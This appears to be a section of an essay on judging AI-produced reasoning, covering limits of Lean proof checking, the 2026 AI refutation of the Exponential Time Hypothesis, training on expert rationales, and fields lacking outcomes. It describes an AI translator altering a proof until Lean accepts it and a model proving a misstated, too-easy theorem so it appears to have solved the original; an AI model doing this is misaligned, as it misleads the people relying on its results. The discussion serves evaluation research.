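The checker could have a bug. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every Lean proof has to pass through a small trusted program called the kernel. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs, and people found several in the kernel and in other checkers. Users can reduce the risk by running a proof through several independent checkers, and Breitner has written one that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

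A more common problem is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean allows the numbers to be zero, which makes the statement false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any proof of the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy would be worse, since a model could then prove it and appear to have solved the original problem. Of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

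Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In such a case the formal proof establishes the theorem, but the written proof could still contain a gap. Grading the written reasoning therefore requires comparing the two proofs.

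Lean's verdict also doesn't depend on how the author found the proof. A model could have reached it by insight, by trying thousands of dead ends or by adapting something from its training data. Proof checking is thus an excellent standard for validity, at least for the formal version of an argument, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

### A proof with no expert rationale to match

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and it is met if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings can take $2^n$ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method needs exponential time, at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

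In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $O$ allows for a constant multiple. The exponent is $n$ times a fraction, $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Whatever value of $c$ someone proposes, the exponent eventually falls below $cn$, so the hypothesis is false.

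No expert could have supplied a reference proof, because no expert had one, and experts had reasons to expect the opposite of results like this. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier about similar conjectures. One was that no method for finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of $n$ numbers is substantially faster than about $n^2$ steps. The reasons he gave for believing it were that many people had failed to find a faster method and that it was his opinion. He acknowledged that the failures weren't mathematical evidence. AI-produced work has since refuted that conjecture too, so a benchmark built on such beliefs would have marked the true answer wrong.

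The case also shows the limits of a Lean check. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof has $(\log\log n)^2$ where the paper has $\log\log n$. The method in the Lean proof is slightly slower but still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic warns in its own notes that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements but didn't compare them with the papers.

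Anthropic reports that its model found the method after writing 14 million tokens (pieces of words) with no human input. A search that long can't fit in a finished paper, which states why the result is true and leaves out most of what the model tried.

Experts were still needed to make the argument understandable. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, and that a team rewrote it before its release. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own.

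These later proofs would make good teaching material but a poor answer key for the original, because a simplification leaves steps out on purpose.

It is also possible to check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof, but he couldn't explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked.

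The refutation also affected expert rationales that had nothing to do with AI. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger one. Some use it to argue that nobody can find $k$ mutually connected points in a network much faster than by trying every group of $k$. The premise of that argument has been refuted, but as Computational Complexity notes, its conclusion may still be true. An expert's answer can therefore be right even when the rationale for it is wrong.

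### What models learn from experts' reasons

If expert rationales added nothing of value to the answers, training a model on them should help no more than training it on the answers alone. Wu and colleagues trained three small models on clinicians' reasoning from about 13,000 of the case reports in *MedCaseReasoning*. They tested the models on new cases from that collection and on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), a source not used in the training. The table shows results before and after training. Accuracy is the share of cases with at least one correct diagnosis in ten tries.

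| Model | Step recall | Accuracy | Accuracy on *NEJM* cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% → 52.2% | 38.2% → 50.1% | 29.5% → 34.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 45.1% → 48.5% | 33.2% → 47.9% | 21.2% → 30.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4% → 48.6% | 28.7% → 42.5% | 12.3% → 25.2% |

Wu and colleagues summarize this as an average relative gain of 29% in accuracy and 41% in step recall. Their results for the individual models give 41% for accuracy and 29% for recall, so they seem to have switched the two figures. The gains are large either way, and the improvement on the *NEJM* cases suggests that the models learned something about diagnosis beyond the style of one collection.

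It is less clear that they learned it from the reasons. The training texts also contained the diagnoses, and Wu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same cases with the diagnoses alone. LLaMA's accuracy rose by almost 15 percentage points while its step recall rose by only about 3, so seeing thousands of cases with their diagnoses may explain much of its improvement.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on 18 tasks outside medicine. They trained one copy of a small model on questions, rationales and answers, and another on questions and answers only. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four sets of mathematics problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. The harm disappeared when they replaced the rationales with blank filler of the same length, so the content of the rationales must have caused it.

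In one failure, the task was to classify the kind of answer a question calls for. Given "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?", the copy of the model trained on rationales restated the question and concluded that it was about a thing, but the official label was "human beings". That label is debatable, but other failures were plain errors of logic or missed the point of the question. The tasks where performance fell tended to be easy ones that require little reasoning.

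This is weaker evidence against expert rationales than the paper's title suggests, because GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales. The finding that harder tasks benefit more offers some support to Wu and colleagues, since diagnosing unusual diseases is hard. A better experiment would train three copies of one model on the same case reports, one with the diagnosis alone, one with a model's rationale added and one with the clinician's rationale added. If the copy trained on clinicians' rationales did best, that would be good evidence that those rationales contain useful medical information. It wouldn't show that the clinicians reached their diagnoses for the reasons they gave, or that the trained model's explanations accurately describe how it reaches its answers.

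### When no outcome arrives

In law, a court's ruling can serve as an outcome for checking whether a model predicted the court's decision, but it can't show whether that decision was correct. A higher court may reverse the ruling, but the reversal is also a judgment by experts.

The outcomes of a policy can take years to appear, and they have many causes. If obesity falls a decade after a country starts taxing sugary drinks, researchers can't observe the same country without the tax to see whether the tax was responsible. They can compare it with similar countries, but they will disagree about which countries are similar enough. A government that wants a model's advice on the tax has to judge that advice before the outcomes are known.

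In ethics, there may be no later outcome that shows whether a model's answer was right. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to tell a dying patient a painful truth that the patient hasn't asked about. Later events can show how distressed the patient was, but not how much that distress should count against honesty.

Some parts of an argument in these fields can still be checked. A reviewer can confirm that a statute contains the words a model quotes, or that an earlier tax had the effect the model cites. People have to weigh the rest of the argument themselves, and expert rationales are a natural place to look for considerations the model has missed. But without outcomes, it is also harder to establish that the experts are right, because a moral philosopher has no equivalent of a radiologist's record of confirmed diagnoses.
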